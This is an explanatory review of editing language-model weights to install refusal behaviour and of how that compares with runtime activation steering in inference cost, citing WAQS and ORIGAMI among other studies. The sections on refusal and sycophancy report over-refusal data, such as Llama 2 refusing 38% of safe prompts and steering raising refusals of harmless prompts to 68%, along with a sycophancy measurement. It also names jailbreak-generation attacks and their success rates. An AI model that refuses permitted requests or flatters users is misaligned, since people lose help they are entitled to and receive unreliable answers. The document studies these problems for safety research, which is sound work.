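# Editing a language model's weights to install safety behaviour, and what it does to inference speed

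## Where safety behaviour can be installed, and what inference speed means

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that fill its matrices, store what it learned in training. Developers save the weights in a file called a checkpoint, which a serving system loads to answer users. Training usually teaches a model to decline some requests, such as those for help with a bomb, and to answer the rest. Developers can change this behaviour afterwards with a weight edit, which alters some of the weights once, before the model goes into service. The main advantage of a weight edit is speed. The edited model does the same amount of computation for each token as the original, whereas methods applied during generation add work to every request. How much time this saves depends on how a transformer,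 the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, uses its weights to produce text.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer keeps a vector for each token of the text, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from this vector and adds its result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

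Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It consists of a few dozen heads working in parallel, and each head copies something from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately, with thousands of simple units, or neurons. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, write the two steps like this, with r for the residual stream and norm for a rescaling of the vector:

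r ← r + Attention(norm(r))

r ← r + MLP(norm(r))

Most safety edits target one or both of the matrices that write to the residual stream. In the attention block, the output projection (o_proj in most code) turns each head's result into a vector as wide as the stream. In the MLP block, the down-projection (down_proj) does the same for the neurons. Each neuron adds its own column of the matrix, multiplied by the neuron's activation. Changing a column changes the sum that every later layer receives, because whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it.

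After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the layers again. A 300-token answer takes roughly 300 passes through the layers.

### Training, editing, or intervening at runtime

Most safety behaviour comes from training by gradient descent. The training program calculates how to change each weight to make the desired answers more likely, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over many examples or human preference judgements. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that compares ways to adapt models, rates full fine-tuning as reliable at changing the targeted behaviour, but says it needs a lot of compute and data and is liable to disturb unrelated abilities.

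Runtime intervention leaves the weights unchanged. Its best-known form is activation steering, which changes a layer's activations (the numbers it produces for each token) during generation. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) builds the steering vector in the usual way. It sorts the model's answers to a set of prompts into those that show the behaviour and those that don't, averages a block's output over each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The serving software then adds some multiple of that vector at chosen layers. Other runtime methods include probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations and can trigger a refusal, and separate models that screen the prompt or the answer. A system prompt with safety instructions is also a runtime method, since the model has to process it along with the user's text. An operator can switch off any of these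 methods between one request and the next, an advantage that an edit lacks.

A weight edit changes the checkpoint once. The simplest kind is scaling. Chu and colleagues multiply the output matrices of selected heads and neurons by a constant, so that these components add more to the stream than before. Another common kind is the rank-one update. Take a matrix W that writes to the stream, a direction u in the stream (often the steering vector) and a direction k among the matrix's inputs. With λ for the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

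W′ = W + λukᵀ

For an input h, the edited matrix W′ gives the output Wh + λu(kᵀh). The number kᵀh measures how far h points along k, so the edit pushes the output along u by an amount that depends on the input, and has no effect when h is at right angles to k. Plain steering adds the same vector for every input, so it is not interchangeable with this edit in general, although some steering rules can be folded into the weights exactly. In Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, one layer's down-projection matrix has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, or about 59 million entries. The vectors u and k together hold 18,432 numbers, and W′ is the same size as W.

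Editing and fine-tuning overlap. Scaling needs no training, and Sun and colleagues compute their rank-one updates from a formula. But the edit in *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) comes from two short fine-tuning runs, one that teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts and one that teaches it to comply. Both runs may change only a selected part of the network, typically less than 5% of the weights. The edit is the difference between the two results, multiplied by a strength factor. One of the "knowledge editing" methods tested in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is fine-tuning on attack prompts paired with safe answers. Both fine-tuning methods still count as edits because the change is small or targeted and happens once.

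Serving speed doesn't depend on how the new weights were produced. In their own comparison of methods, Sun and colleagues list ordinary fine-tuning as having zero inference overhead too. The same is true of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training a small add-on, provided the developer merges the add-on into the weights. Speed is therefore a reason to prefer an edit to a runtime method, but not to fine-tuning. The case for edits over fine-tuning has to rest on their needing fewer resources to prepare and having fewer side effects.

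### From editing facts to editing refusals

Weight editing began as a way to change facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, with the example of moving Seattle's Space Needle to Paris. Experiments on GPT-2 XL suggested that the model recalls such a fact in the MLP blocks of its middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME treats the down-projection matrix there as a lookup table. The key is the average input that reaches the matrix when a text ends in "Space Needle". The value is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model continue with "Paris". A closed formula then gives the rank-one update that ties the key to the value while disturbing other stored keys as little as possible. ROME works for a single fact but fails when many are edited. *Mass-Editing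 Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 10,000 facts in sequence in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Afterwards the model answered 21.0% of the edited questions as intended, compared with 26.4% before any editing, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. The paper's own method, MEMIT, solves for all the facts together and spreads the change over six layers. It reached 96.7% on the edited questions and kept 26.6% on the unrelated ones. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still treats MEMIT as the representative method. A refusal, however, has to cover a whole class of requests in any wording, and Dong and colleagues note that ROME and MEMIT don't directly suit that job because they rewrite discrete associations. Safety researchers still changed a few matrices directly, but to install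 a behaviour instead of a fact. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) divides the field into knowledge editing and behavioural editing, which includes refusal.

### What inference speed means

Inference means running a trained model, and it has two phases. In prompt processing, or prefill, the model handles all the prompt's tokens at once and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, for later use. In token generation, or decode, it then produces one token per pass. Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the two phases strain different parts of the chip. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic that can be done in parallel, so computing power often limits its speed. Memory limits the speed of decode, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights for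 every pass and does little computation with them each time.

*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up 14 GB. Nvidia's A100 chip reads 2,039 GB per second from its memory, so reading the weights once takes about 7 milliseconds. This limits a single user to about 145 tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies.

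Engineers report speed with three figures:

- Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Prefill and queueing account for most of it.
- Inter-token latency is the gap between one generated token and the next. Some papers use the name time per output token.
- Throughput is the number of tokens a system processes per second across all its users.

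The last two trade off against each other. *SiFAR* (2026) describes how serving systems group several users' requests into a batch so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* that larger batches raised throughput, with diminishing gains, but made each user wait longer per token. A claim that a method is 10% faster therefore means little without the batch size. The mix of requests also matters. Wang and colleagues found that, with answers fixed at 128 tokens, prefill took longer than decode once prompts exceeded about 2,000 tokens. A check that runs only on the prompt and a steering step that runs on every generated token would therefore affect total time quite differently depending on which phase takes longer.

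### The same-shape argument and its gaps

*A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) approximates the time for one answer as

total time ≈ prefill time + (output tokens × decode time per token)

Prefill time is about 2bsP/F, where b is the batch size, s the prompt length, P the number of parameters and F the chip's operations per second. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per weight. Decode time per token is about 2P divided by the memory bandwidth, where the 2 is the number of bytes per weight. Neither formula depends on the values of the weights. An edited matrix has the same dimensions and number format as the original, so P is unchanged and each token needs the same operations and memory reads, whether the edit changes one column or every matrix in the model. The only edits this argument doesn't cover are those that add something new,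 such as an extra module.

Editing the weights adds no work per token, but the time this saves depends on the runtime alternative. Adding a steering vector at one layer of Llama-3-8B takes 4,096 additions per token, which is negligible next to the roughly 16 billion operations in the whole pass. The software that adds the vector may still slow inference, because a hook that interrupts the pass can stop the server from using a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the server replays without waiting for instructions from the CPU. Sun and colleagues, who argue for edits, concede that further engineering could in principle remove this obstacle. A separate screening model adds more work, because it has its own weights to fetch. The saving could be anywhere from negligible to large, and only measurements against a well-built alternative can show which.

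The other gap is the number of output tokens. At 7 milliseconds per token, a 30-token refusal takes 0.2 seconds and a full answer of 500 tokens takes 3.5 seconds. An edit that makes a model refuse more will therefore look faster in any test that measures seconds per request, even if half the new refusals are mistakes. An edit that damages a model can make it look slower, if the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Some edits change output length on purpose. Sun and colleagues, for example, use the same procedure for safety and for shortening the written reasoning of models that think step by step.

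### Refusal, over-refusal and utility

The harmful refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless ones. Utility means scores on tasks unrelated to the edit, commonly MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect harmful refusal rate. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for excessive refusal with 250 safe prompts that use similar words to unsafe ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

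How often a model refuses harmless prompts does not indicate how often it answers toxic ones unsafely. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two rates (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts and answered 11.70% of the toxic ones unsafely, while both rates were below 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

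That correlation compares different models, each with its own training. Within a single model, a stronger push towards refusal can easily increase refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Röttger and colleagues saw full refusals of safe prompts rise from 0.8% to 9.6% when they gave Mistral-7B a protective system prompt. When Kasliwal and colleagues used plain activation steering to make Gemma-3-4B refuse requests about crime, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 34.8% to 90.2%, but refusals of harmless prompts also rose, from 0.4% to 68.0%.

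The figures also depend on the choice of judge. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models assess every response, and the two gave similar over-refusal rates but quite different harmful-compliance rates. Their scheme also has a category for safe compliance, because a model can respond harmlessly to a toxic prompt without refusing it, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that the responses were harmful.

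Evaluations have to report utility alongside both rates because a broken model can pass as a safe one. Dong and colleagues found edited models that answered attacks with strings like "Car. Car. Car. Car", which safety classifiers typically don't flag, and called this pseudo-detoxification. Utility tests catch some of the damage, but the choice of test matters. MMLU answers are single letters, so a model that falls into loops in free text might still do well on it, whereas GSM8K answers normally need several lines of working.

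## Folding a steering rule into the weights: the WAQS method

The simplest steering rule adds the same vector to the activations of every token, and a developer can often store that vector in the checkpoint instead of adding it during inference. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, with a method that makes LLaMA models answer more truthfully by pushing the outputs of 48 attention heads along directions associated with true answers. Within each layer the pushes add up to one constant vector, so they could write it into the bias of the attention block's output projection, which is the list of constants the projection adds after multiplying its input by its matrix.

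Adding a constant vector shifts every activation by the same amount, whether it already shows the behaviour or is far from it. Rules that compute the shift from the current activation avoid this, but they normally have to run at every token. *WAQS* (Weight Absorption for Quadratic probing and affine Steering; Zhu and Khalili, 2026) describes a rule that depends on the activation but can still be folded into the weights.

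### The quadratic probe

WAQS starts by training a probe that scores how strongly an activation x shows a concept such as truthfulness:

f(x) = xᵀWₚx + wₚᵀx + bₚ

The symmetric matrix Wₚ weighs products of pairs of activation values, the vector wₚ weighs single values, and bₚ is a number. The quadratic term lets the boundary between the two classes curve. If Wₚ is zero, this is an ordinary linear probe, which has a flat boundary.

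The score rises fastest along the gradient, which is 2Wₚx + wₚ. Steering adds α times the gradient to the activation, where α sets the strength:

T(x) = x + α(2Wₚx + wₚ) = (I + 2αWₚ)x + αwₚ

Here I is the identity matrix. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α suppresses it. The push changes with x, but T is affine, meaning that it multiplies the input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.

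Zhu and Khalili explain the push with a statistical model. Suppose activations with the concept and activations without it form two Gaussian clouds, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋. The best probe is then quadratic, and its gradient is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x)

This is a pull towards the centre of the first cloud minus a pull towards the centre of the second, and each pull is strongest in the directions where its cloud is narrow. If the clouds have the same covariance, x cancels out and a constant vector remains. If both covariances are the identity matrix, that vector is the difference between the means, which is the usual steering vector. Under this model, a quadratic probe can help only if the two groups of activations differ in covariance.

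For activations with 4,096 values, a full Wₚ has about 16.8 million entries. Zhu and Khalili therefore build it from two narrow matrices U and V, as ½(UVᵀ + VUᵀ), and usually give each matrix a single column. The single-column probe has 12,289 parameters and takes about 1.5 seconds to train, twice as long as a linear probe.

### Folding the rule into a layer

Suppose a layer with matrix W and bias b produces the activation, so that x = Wh + b for an input h. Substituting this into the steering map gives

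T(Wh + b) = (I + 2αWₚ)Wh + (I + 2αWₚ)b + αwₚ

The result is again a matrix times h plus a constant. A layer with these weights therefore produces the steered activation directly:

W′ = (I + 2αWₚ)W

b′ = (I + 2αWₚ)b + αwₚ

A small example shows that steering at runtime and folding the rule into the weights give the same output. Let α = 0.2, let Wₚ have 0.5 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let wₚ = (0, 1). The layer has the matrix [[2, 0], [1, 1]] and no bias, so the input (1, 1) gives (2, 2). The gradient at that output is (2, 1), so steering at runtime adds (0.4, 0.2) and yields (2.4, 2.2). Folding the rule multiplies the layer's matrix by I + 2αWₚ, which has 1.2 and 1 on its diagonal. The new matrix is [[2.4, 0], [1, 1]] and the new bias is (0, 0.2). For the same input, the folded layer gives (2.4, 2) + (0, 0.2) = (2.4, 2.2). The change still depends on the input. For (3, 1),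 the original layer gives (6, 4) and the folded layer gives (7.2, 4.2), so the first value increases by 1.2, compared with 0.4 for the input (1, 1).

If U and V each have a single column, u and v, the new matrix is W + αu(Wᵀv)ᵀ + αv(Wᵀu)ᵀ. The two added terms are rank-one updates to W.

A rule that acts on a layer's input folds in similarly. The matrix becomes W(I + 2αWₚ) and the bias gains αWwₚ. In either case, the developer has to choose α before folding. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) made the same point about an earlier affine rule, which adds no overhead at inference once fused into the weights but has to be applied at runtime if an operator wants to adjust its strength.

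### Which rules fold

Proposition 1 in the WAQS paper sets the limit of the method. For any probe f with continuous second derivatives, the map that steers along its gradient, T(x) = x + α∇f(x) with α ≠ 0, is affine if and only if f is a polynomial of degree at most two. If T is affine, so is ∇f(x) = (T(x) − x)/α, which means the second derivatives of f are constant and f is at most quadratic. Conversely, if f is at most quadratic, its gradient is affine, and so is T. A cubic term can't be folded into the weights, because the gradient of x³ is 3x² and no fixed matrix can square its input.

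The proposition covers only steering along a probe's gradient. A linear layer can absorb any affine map, and many affine maps are not the gradient step of any probe, so some steering rules that don't come from quadratic probes can also be folded into the weights.

A steering rule with a threshold, such as "steer only if the prompt looks harmful", cannot be folded into the weights because it is not an affine map. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical version, in which the software compares the activation with a stored centre for malicious prompts and adds the refusal vector only if the two are similar enough. Conditional activation steering (CAST) works this way. Suppose the activation is a single number and the rule adds 10 to anything above 3, so that 0 stays at 0 and 4 moves to 14. An affine map sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs,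 so it would have to send 2 to 7, but the rule leaves 2 unchanged.

The failure extends beyond one bad midpoint, because an affine map that leaves every point in some region of activation space unchanged, however small the region, must leave every other point unchanged too. An affine map therefore cannot act as a gate, which has to leave the harmless region alone and still change activations in the harmful one.

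The switch would need a non-linear unit whose output is near zero below the threshold and near one above it. The MLP block has non-linear neurons, so a developer could in principle overwrite a few. Their input weights would measure the activation along the harmfulness direction, a bias would set the threshold, and their columns in the down-projection would hold the refusal vector. But overwriting neurons destroys their original function, and adding new ones changes the shape of the matrices. The result of the harmfulness check on the prompt also has to reach the tokens of the answer, which an MLP neuron can't do alone because it works on one token at a time. Proposition 1 only rules out folding non-linear probes into a linear layer, so it doesn't support Zhu and Khalili's inference that no engineering can remove the probes' runtime overhead.

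AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues' own method, comes about as close to a gate as a linear rule can. It changes an activation h to h + λΔh, where λ is the strength and Δ is a matrix fitted so that Δh is almost zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector for malicious ones. This can work if benign activations occupy only some of the dimensions and malicious ones extend outside them. Sheng and colleagues apply Δ at runtime, but the rule is linear, so a developer could fold it into the output of a single block. Giving up the gate may worsen the trade-off, though. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), whose method sets a separate gate value for each token, reports a consistently better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models.

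### The skip path

The algebra is exact for the output of one block, apart from rounding. Steering the whole residual stream is another matter. Write M for I + 2αWₚ and r for the stream before an MLP block. Steering the stream after the block gives

M(r + MLP(norm(r))) + αwₚ

whereas folding the rule into the block's down-projection gives

r + M·MLP(norm(r)) + αwₚ

The constant comes out the same, but the folded model never multiplies r by M, because r passes along the skip path, which has no matrix to edit. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) analysed this difference in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. Editing the block's output matrix leaves the skip term fixed, while steering after the block changes both terms together, so neither method can fully reproduce the other's effect. Folding misses a large part of the block's output. In the Llama model they measured, the MLP's output had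 only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full block output, depending on the layer.

Zhu and Khalili concede in their discussion that quadratic steering of the residual stream generally has to run at inference, but in their appendix they claim that weight absorption works across attention, MLP and residual-stream positions. As evidence they give TruthfulQA scores for steering at seven positions. The best multiple-choice score, 0.300, came from the residual stream before attention in layer 23. This score can show that steering there is useful without showing that the rule can be folded into the weights there, and the paper's algebra implies that it can't be.

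They also propose folding a rule that acts just after a normalisation step into the matrices that take the resulting vector as input. For attention, these are the query, key and value matrices. For the MLP, the paper names the up-projection, but Llama's MLP also has a gate matrix that takes the same input, so the developer would have to edit both.

One useful rule can be folded into the weights so that it applies to the whole stream. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) remove a direction d, such as the refusal direction, by subtracting d(dᵀh) from every activation h. In WAQS terms, this is the case Wₚ = −½ddᵀ, wₚ = 0 and α = 1. To fold it in, the developer multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding, by I − ddᵀ. The stream is the sum of what these matrices write, so it then has no component along d.

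### Models without biases

The constant αwₚ has to be stored in a bias, and many models have none. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architecture, explains that Llama-style models leave biases out of their attention and MLP layers because the large matrices have worked well without them. Hugging Face's *Llama 2* documentation lists two settings, attention_bias and mlp_bias, both off by default. A developer can switch one on, put the constant in the edited layer's bias and set the other new biases to zero. This adds very little arithmetic. In Raschka's example, a matrix with 16.8 million weights gains a bias of 4,096 values. But the checkpoint now has biases that the original lacked, and the serving software has to support them.

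Zhu and Khalili promise a standard checkpoint that needs no custom code. They ran experiments on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B but don't discuss the bias terms these models lack. A published LLaMA checkpoint, *honest_llama_7B* by jujipotle, has Li and colleagues' constant vectors folded in. Its loading instructions allow code from the repository to run, but it is unclear from the model card whether the biases are the reason.

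Glass and colleagues state that a constant offset cannot go into the weights, which is true if "weights" means only the matrices. Dropping the constant would limit what the rule can do because, as they point out, a rule that only amplifies a direction cannot induce a feature that is absent from the activation.

### Truthfulness

Zhu and Khalili compared rank-one quadratic probes with four other kinds of steering on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two of the four use a constant vector, taken from either a linear probe or the difference in means. The other two, angular and spherical steering, rotate the activations. They steered the 18th attention head in layer 14, where Li and colleagues' probes had been most accurate in the original LLaMA-7B. A head's output reaches the residual stream only through the output projection, so steering there avoids the skip-path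 problem.

GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. On Llama-2-7B the quadratic probe scored 20.43% on the product of the two rates, compared with 19.30% for spherical steering, 18.82% for the difference in means and 13.28% for the linear probe. It also had the highest share of true answers, 41.62%, which implies that only about half its answers were informative. Its lead was smaller on the multiple-choice questions, where it scored 35.37% on the main measure and the others scored 33.78–34.02%, with overlapping error ranges. Fluency was slightly worse, with a loss on ordinary text of 2.41, compared with 2.13 for the linear probe. On Gemma-3-12B the quadratic probe's product was 20.68%, and no other method exceeded 17.55%. The comparison omits the unsteered models, so it doesn't show how much any method improved truthfulness.

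Zhu and Khalili also tested whether it mattered that the quadratic probe's push depends on the activation. They kept the trained probe but replaced its push with the average push over the training examples. The product fell from 20.43% to 13.47%, about the level of the linear probe. This is good evidence that the quadratic probe works by adapting its push to the activation. It is weaker evidence that a quadratic probe is needed, because the difference in means, also a constant vector, came within 1.6 points of the quadratic probe's original score.

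### Refusal and utility

The refusal experiment used Llama-2-7B and three automated methods for writing jailbreak prompts: GCG, TAP and GPTFuzz. The first three rows give the percentage of attacks that succeeded, where lower is better. The other rows give accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

| Test | Quadratic probe | Linear probe | Difference in means | Angular steering | Spherical steering |
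|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| TAP | 4.0 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| GPTFuzz | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MMLU | 47.30 | 47.27 | 47.23 | 47.31 | 46.94 |
| GSM8K | 22.36 | 21.83 | 22.59 | 22.51 | 19.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | 49.57 | 49.23 | 48.97 | 49.23 | 47.44 |

Zhu and Khalili write that all three attacks succeeded least often against the quadratic probe, but spherical steering stopped every GCG attack, though it reduced utility somewhat. The quadratic probe beat angular steering by only 0.2 points on one attack. More complex probes didn't consistently help. TAP succeeded 1.0% of the time with four columns in U and V, but with eight its success rate returned to 4.0% and GPTFuzz's rose to 5%.

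This comparison also leaves out the unsteered model. Llama 2 already refused readily, so much of the safety shown here may come from its original training, and the utility scores can't be used to measure how much the edit reduced utility. Zhu and Khalili also didn't report an over-refusal rate. When choosing α, they tracked the log-odds that a reply to a harmless prompt begins with a refusal, and accepted log-odds between −13 and −12. The unsteered model's log-odds were −13.2, so every accepted edit made refusals of harmless prompts slightly more likely, though still very unlikely.

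### Sycophancy

For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Zhu and Khalili measured how far steering shifted the model's preference between two answers labelled A and B. Quadratic steering reduced the preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.078, compared with 0.036 for a linear probe and 0.040 for contrastive activation addition, a form of difference-in-means steering. When they steered towards sycophancy instead, the increases were 0.032, 0.005 and 0.007 respectively. Quadratic steering's advantage is large in relative terms, but all the shifts are small. The test also measures only a single token, so the effect on written answers is unknown. The paper doesn't name the model or give utility scores for this test. On a related set of questions about corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the methods performed almost equally.

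### What the speed test measured

Zhu and Khalili measured speed on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model and the folded one both generated 2,636.7 tokens per second. Adding a constant vector at runtime instead lowered the rate by 0.3%, to 2,629.1. It also slowed prompt processing by 0.9% and delayed the first token by 0.1 milliseconds. Zhu and Khalili don't report the batch size, but these rates are far too high for a single user, so the server must have been handling many requests at once.

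The measurement confirms that folding adds no noticeable delay, but it also shows that folding saves little time over steering with a constant vector in this set-up. Zhu and Khalili claim a larger saving over input-dependent steering, but they inferred it from the number of operations and didn't time the quadratic rule running at inference.

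## What runtime steering costs: the ORIGAMI measurements

In Zhu and Khalili's speed test, adding a constant vector during generation reduced throughput by 0.3%. Other researchers have measured slowdowns of several hundred per cent for the same operation. Most of the difference comes from the serving software, so the time a weight edit saves depends on which software would otherwise do the steering. The most detailed measurements are in *ORIGAMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026), which presents a system of the same name for running steering and monitoring methods inside a high-throughput server.

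### Why a few thousand additions can slow a server

Steering adds little arithmetic. Even at all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the additions make up less than 0.001% of the operations for a token. It also adds little memory, since at two bytes per number, a 4,096-number vector takes up 8 KB and the weights take up 16 GB. If speed depended only on arithmetic and memory, no test could detect a slowdown from steering.

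The slowdown comes from how a GPU receives its work. One pass through the model runs hundreds of small GPU programs, called kernels, which do things like multiply by a matrix or normalise a vector. By default, the CPU launches each kernel separately, and since many kernels finish within microseconds, the GPU often waits for the next launch. Serving systems such as vLLM, a widely used open-source server, avoid this wait by recording the kernel launches as CUDA graphs at start-up, for a fixed set of batch sizes, and replaying them.

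A CUDA graph replays a recording with fixed kernels, shapes and memory addresses. Research code usually steers with a hook, a Python function that the software calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. No Python code runs between layers during a replay, so the hook would never run. Research tools therefore work in eager mode, without CUDA graphs, and the CPU launches each kernel individually. A hook at one layer thus slows down every layer, largely regardless of the vector's size.

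Steering can also force the server to split a fused kernel, which performs several steps at once and keeps the intermediate results on the chip instead of writing them to memory and reading them back. The split is necessary when a method has to read or change one of those results. FlashAttention, the best-known fused kernel, computes attention without writing the attention scores to the GPU's main memory, but some jailbreak detectors need those scores. Blum and colleagues wrote a variant of FlashAttention that exports only the scores above a threshold. With 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, it reduced throughput by 5.2%, while computing the scores a second time reduced it by 19.9%.

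Steering fewer activations doesn't by itself make a server faster, because the size of the vector hardly matters and a hook has to interrupt the forward pass either way. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes at most 100 activations, where earlier methods change hundreds or thousands, and reports higher average accuracy on three models. But its method multiplies each selected activation by a factor that stays fixed after calibration, so a developer could build the scaling into the weights instead. Each activation in an attention head's output multiplies one column of the output projection, and scaling that column by the same factor gives the same result for every token without a hook.

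### How ORIGAMI keeps steering inside the recording

ORIGAMI extends vLLM. A developer writes a few lines of code to specify whether an application reads or changes activations, at which layers, at what point within the layer, and under what condition. A compiler then inserts the application's kernels into the model's forward pass before the server records its CUDA graphs, so replaying a graph also runs those kernels.

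This works even for conditional refusal, a gate that no affine edit can reproduce. In Blum and colleagues' example, one kernel compares the activation at layer 12 with a stored vector and writes the result to a small area of GPU memory. Kernels at layers 15 to 23 read the result without going through the CPU and add the refusal vector only if the similarity exceeded a threshold.

The same trick lets the software treat users in one batch differently. A buffer at a fixed address holds one bit for each request-application pair. Before every pass, the software fills in the bits for the current batch, and each kernel acts only on the requests whose bit is set. The software can also switch an application off for everyone by disabling that application's kernels in the recorded graph between passes, which takes microseconds.

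### The cost of nine applications

Blum and colleagues timed nine steering applications, one at a time, on Nvidia A100 GPUs. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral-Large, although one application suited only Mixtral. Requests arrived fast enough to keep the server full. Prompts had 512 tokens and answers exactly 128, so shorter refusals could not make a steered model look faster. Where no published steering vector existed, they used random ones, which take the same amount of computation, so the results concern only speed.

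The applications reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% compared with unmodified vLLM with CUDA graphs switched on. Steering along a single refusal direction after the MLP block in every layer reduced it the most. A probe that reads one layer was among the applications that reduced it least, and conditional refusal fell in between. A weight edit can replace the every-layer steering, for example by adding a constant push to the biases of the down-projections. The probe and conditional refusal have to stay at runtime, so the average includes several applications that an edit can't replace.

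Some applications made Qwen slightly faster than the unmodified server. Blum and colleagues traced this to the extra code and buffers, which changed the layout of memory. Very small differences in tests like these, including Zhu and Khalili's 0.3%, may therefore be partly due to incidental changes in memory layout.

Steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B with ORIGAMI raised inter-token latency by 1.2%. On the same task, two research tools that run in eager mode, NNsight and TransformerLens, raised it by 154% and 443%. Throughput fell by at least 85% with both tools. NNsight's longer gaps between tokens don't fully explain its drop, so it probably also handled fewer requests at once. Few operators would serve the public with these tools, so comparing an edited checkpoint with an NNsight hook would greatly overstate what the edit saves in production.

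The slowdown grows when several applications run together. With six active on Llama-3.1-8B, Blum and colleagues report a 9.7% loss of throughput. Their token rates for the same experiment give a loss of 8.3%, from 7,435 per second with all six off to 6,815 with all six on. Either way, the loss is roughly 1.5% per application. Weight edits have the advantage here if they don't interfere with one another, because a checkpoint with six edits runs as fast as one with none.

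The comparison with EasySteer, a steering extension for vLLM, is the most useful for judging weight edits. EasySteer can add a single vector inside the full CUDA graph, with overhead about as low as ORIGAMI's. More complex interventions fall back to a split mode, in which the server replays the graph in pieces and runs Python code between them. In this mode, throughput fell by up to 39% and inter-token latency rose by up to 68%. The quadratic WAQS rule multiplies the activation by a matrix before adding anything, so it would probably need the split mode in EasySteer. If so, folding the rule into the weights would avoid a large overhead. In ORIGAMI, a developer could write a kernel for the rule and keep it inside the graph, which would remove most of the advantage of folding.

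### Why other measurements disagree

Three other papers have timed steering at a single layer with one request at a time. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei et al., 2025) tested its own system on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) used Hugging Face's Transformers, a library many researchers use to run models, but doesn't name the model used in the timing test. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) timed two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The table gives the time per generated token.

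| Source | GPU and model | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belitsky and colleagues | H100, unnamed model | about 10 ms | about 15 ms | about +50% |
| Xu and colleagues | A6000, 1.5B model | 14.8 ms | 16.5 ms | +12% |
| Jin and colleagues | A100, Gemma-2-2B | 34.1 ms | 34.5 ms | +1% |
| Jin and colleagues | A100, Gemma-2-9B | 57.2 ms | 57.0 ms | none |

The unsteered times explain much of the disagreement. Gemma-2-2B's weights take up about 5 GB, which an A100 can read in roughly 3 milliseconds. A pass of 34 milliseconds means the GPU was idle most of the time, probably because it was waiting for the CPU to launch each kernel. One more addition makes little difference to a pass that slow. The finding that a steering vector adds almost no time therefore holds for a set-up that a commercial operator would not use.

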